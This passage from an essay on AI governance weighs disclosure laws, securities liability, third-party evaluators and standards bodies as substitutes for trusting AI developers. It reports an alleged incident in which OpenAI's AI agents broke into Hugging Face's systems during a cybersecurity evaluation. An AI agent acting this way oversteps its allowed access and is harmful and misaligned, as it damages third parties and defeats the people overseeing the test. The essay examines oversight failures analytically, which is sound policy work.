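Under the code of practice that accompanies the European law, developers send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish only summaries, and only where these would help address the risks. The hospital may therefore learn less under European law than under California's, even though the European regulator can learn more. The European rules mainly concern competence, because an official with access to a model can examine whether the developer's tests are any good.

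Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement misstated or left out an important fact. They don't have to show that the company meant to deceive them.

Securities law works much better against false statements about facts than against false statements about values. In 2012 shareholders sued Hewlett-Packard because its chief executive had broken the ethics code that he publicly promoted. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017, partly because it regarded the code as "inherently aspirational". By the same reasoning, investors would probably lose if they sued a developer for saying that it puts safety first, but they might win if the developer had reported tests that it never ran. The law can also make a prospectus more reliable for the hospital, but it compensates only investors, so the hospital can't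 sue over the prospectus unless it bought shares.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The first large test in court may not depend on a pledge. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

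That allegation is the complaint the farmer could make. It is about carelessness rather than a broken promise, so if it is sound, a developer that had never published a safety policy would be just as much at fault.

Published commitments could still matter to a case like this. If a company's framework describes the danger that later occurred, it is harder for the company to call that danger unforeseeable. If the company said it had safeguards that it lacked, the state could accuse it of deception as well as carelessness. Unfortunately, using a framework to show that a danger was foreseeable also gives developers a reason to write less about the risks they see.

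The suit is mainly relevant to OpenAI's competence, since the question is whether its precautions were good enough. A verdict against OpenAI would not show whether the company didn't know how to contain its agents or preferred to save time.

### Does enforcement make trust unnecessary?

The law lets the taxi passengers in Schneier's example ignore the driver's character, and airline passengers don't wonder whether the airline cares about them. The objection is that if the law could do the same for AI, the hospital could stop asking what motivates a developer, and the philosophical accounts of trustworthiness would be interesting but useless.

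The case for replacing trust with audits and laws is strong. The hospital wants safe models more than it wants a trustworthy supplier, and laws also protect people who can't investigate anybody's motives. But airline regulators can draw on decades of crashes to specify in detail what a safe aircraft is, and nobody can yet do this for a model that might automate AI research. SB 53 leaves developers to write their own frameworks, and even Europe's regulators depend heavily on developers to identify the risks. As with Baier's plumber, whoever writes the rules can't list everything that matters, so the public still depends on how developers use their remaining discretion.

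Enforcement also requires people to trust the enforcers. The hospital can't read the evidence that Anthropic redacted, so it has to trust that METR interpreted it well. It also has to trust a regulator to read incident reports and act on them. O'Neill argued in her Reith Lectures that a longer chain of guarantees is no better than a short one unless it ends with someone people can trust.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is a weak check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants may not audit people they have lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks the same standards would force METR to withdraw from much of its work on Anthropic. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any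 authority METR has.

The point about authority is the strongest. A bank supervisor works for the state and can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish. But even supervisors with that power can fail to get problems fixed. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse counted 31 unresolved supervisory findings. Its examiners had found many of the bank's problems but had not made the bank fix them in time.

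The point about independence is weaker, because METR's conduct is some evidence against it. An evaluator that was only protecting its friends would not have called their report far from adequate. Social ties might still affect which questions METR asks, and few people outside that community have the skill to check whether they do.

Moving trust to an evaluator can help even if the evaluator is no more virtuous than the developer, because it has different temptations. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of concealing a bad test result, and an evaluator has a 20% chance of missing or concealing it. If these chances are independent, the result stays hidden only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But if the evaluator sees only what the developer chooses to show it, the figure is close to 20% again. METR's access therefore matters a great deal, as does OpenAI's ability to refuse Transluce's requests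 for more access.

The hospital also has to trust each enforcer in a particular domain. METR's skill in measuring AI progress is no evidence that it can judge medical advice, and a regulator that reads incident reports carefully may know nothing about securing model weights. Jones's questions about competence, reasons and signals therefore apply to the enforcers as much as to the developers. These questions may be easier to answer for METR, which sells no models and discloses its conflicts, than for a company about to launch a product.

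An industry standards body, still under discussion, could make the evaluators' work easier to judge by defining an adequate test. It would mainly address competence. If developers controlled the body, they would have an interest in choosing standards they already meet, and the hospital would be relying on them as a group instead of individually. If evaluators, customers and governments could outvote the developers, a developer would find it harder to write a pledge so vague that nobody could show it had been broken.
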